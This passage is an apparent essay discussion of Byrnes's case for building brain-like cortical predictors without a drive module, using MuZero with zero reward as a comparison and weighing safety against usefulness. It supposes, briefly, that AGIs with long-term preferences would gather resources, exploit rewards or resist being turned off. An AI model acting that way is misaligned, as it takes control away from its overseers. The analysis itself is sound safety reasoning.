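A builder could also leave out the drive module. Byrnes gives the example of the reinforcement learner MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. If its reward function always returned 0, it would emit random outputs forever and never develop goals of its own, good or bad. This fits Hawkins's view, which Byrnes more or less accepts, that a cortex by itself has no goals.

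A cortical predictor with no drives is useful for research. Neuroscientists could test thousands of images on it before choosing a few to show a real mouse. A commenter on the connectomics post suggests that studying an emulation might help an AI infer human values, even if the emulation is too slow to run in practice. A predictor trained on human recordings might do the same, though less reliably.

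Leaving out the drive module makes the predictor safer because there is no reward to exploit, nothing to make it resist being turned off, and no formula for friendship to write. But without the module, the predictor can't choose actions or learn from their results, so it loses most of what would make it an agent.

Byrnes considers a less extreme version, an AGI without preferences about the distant future. Such preferences give an agent reason to gather resources and avoid being turned off. He concludes that an AGI without them would get little done, and that another company would overtake it with an AGI that had them. People have a mixture of long-term goals and preferences about how they act in the meantime, and he thinks an AGI might have a similar mixture. His example is an AGI that scores each plan on how many paperclips it would eventually produce and on whether people would remain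 in control throughout.

His argument about competition applies to products that have to act in the world. A laboratory that uses a predictor to study vision isn't competing with those products and has little to gain from adding drives.

The comparison with MuZero is also limited, because MuZero without rewards has never learned to pursue a goal, whereas a predictor trained on a person would have learned from the activity of someone with desires. If the recordings covered the donor's planning and movement, and a builder connected the predictor's output to a body or a computer, the predictor might continue the donor's habits for a while, including ambitious ones. It would have no drives of its own, but it could still take the first steps of a plan that the donor's drives had produced. The drive-free option is therefore safest for a model of the visual cortex with no way to act, which is roughly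 what laboratories have now.
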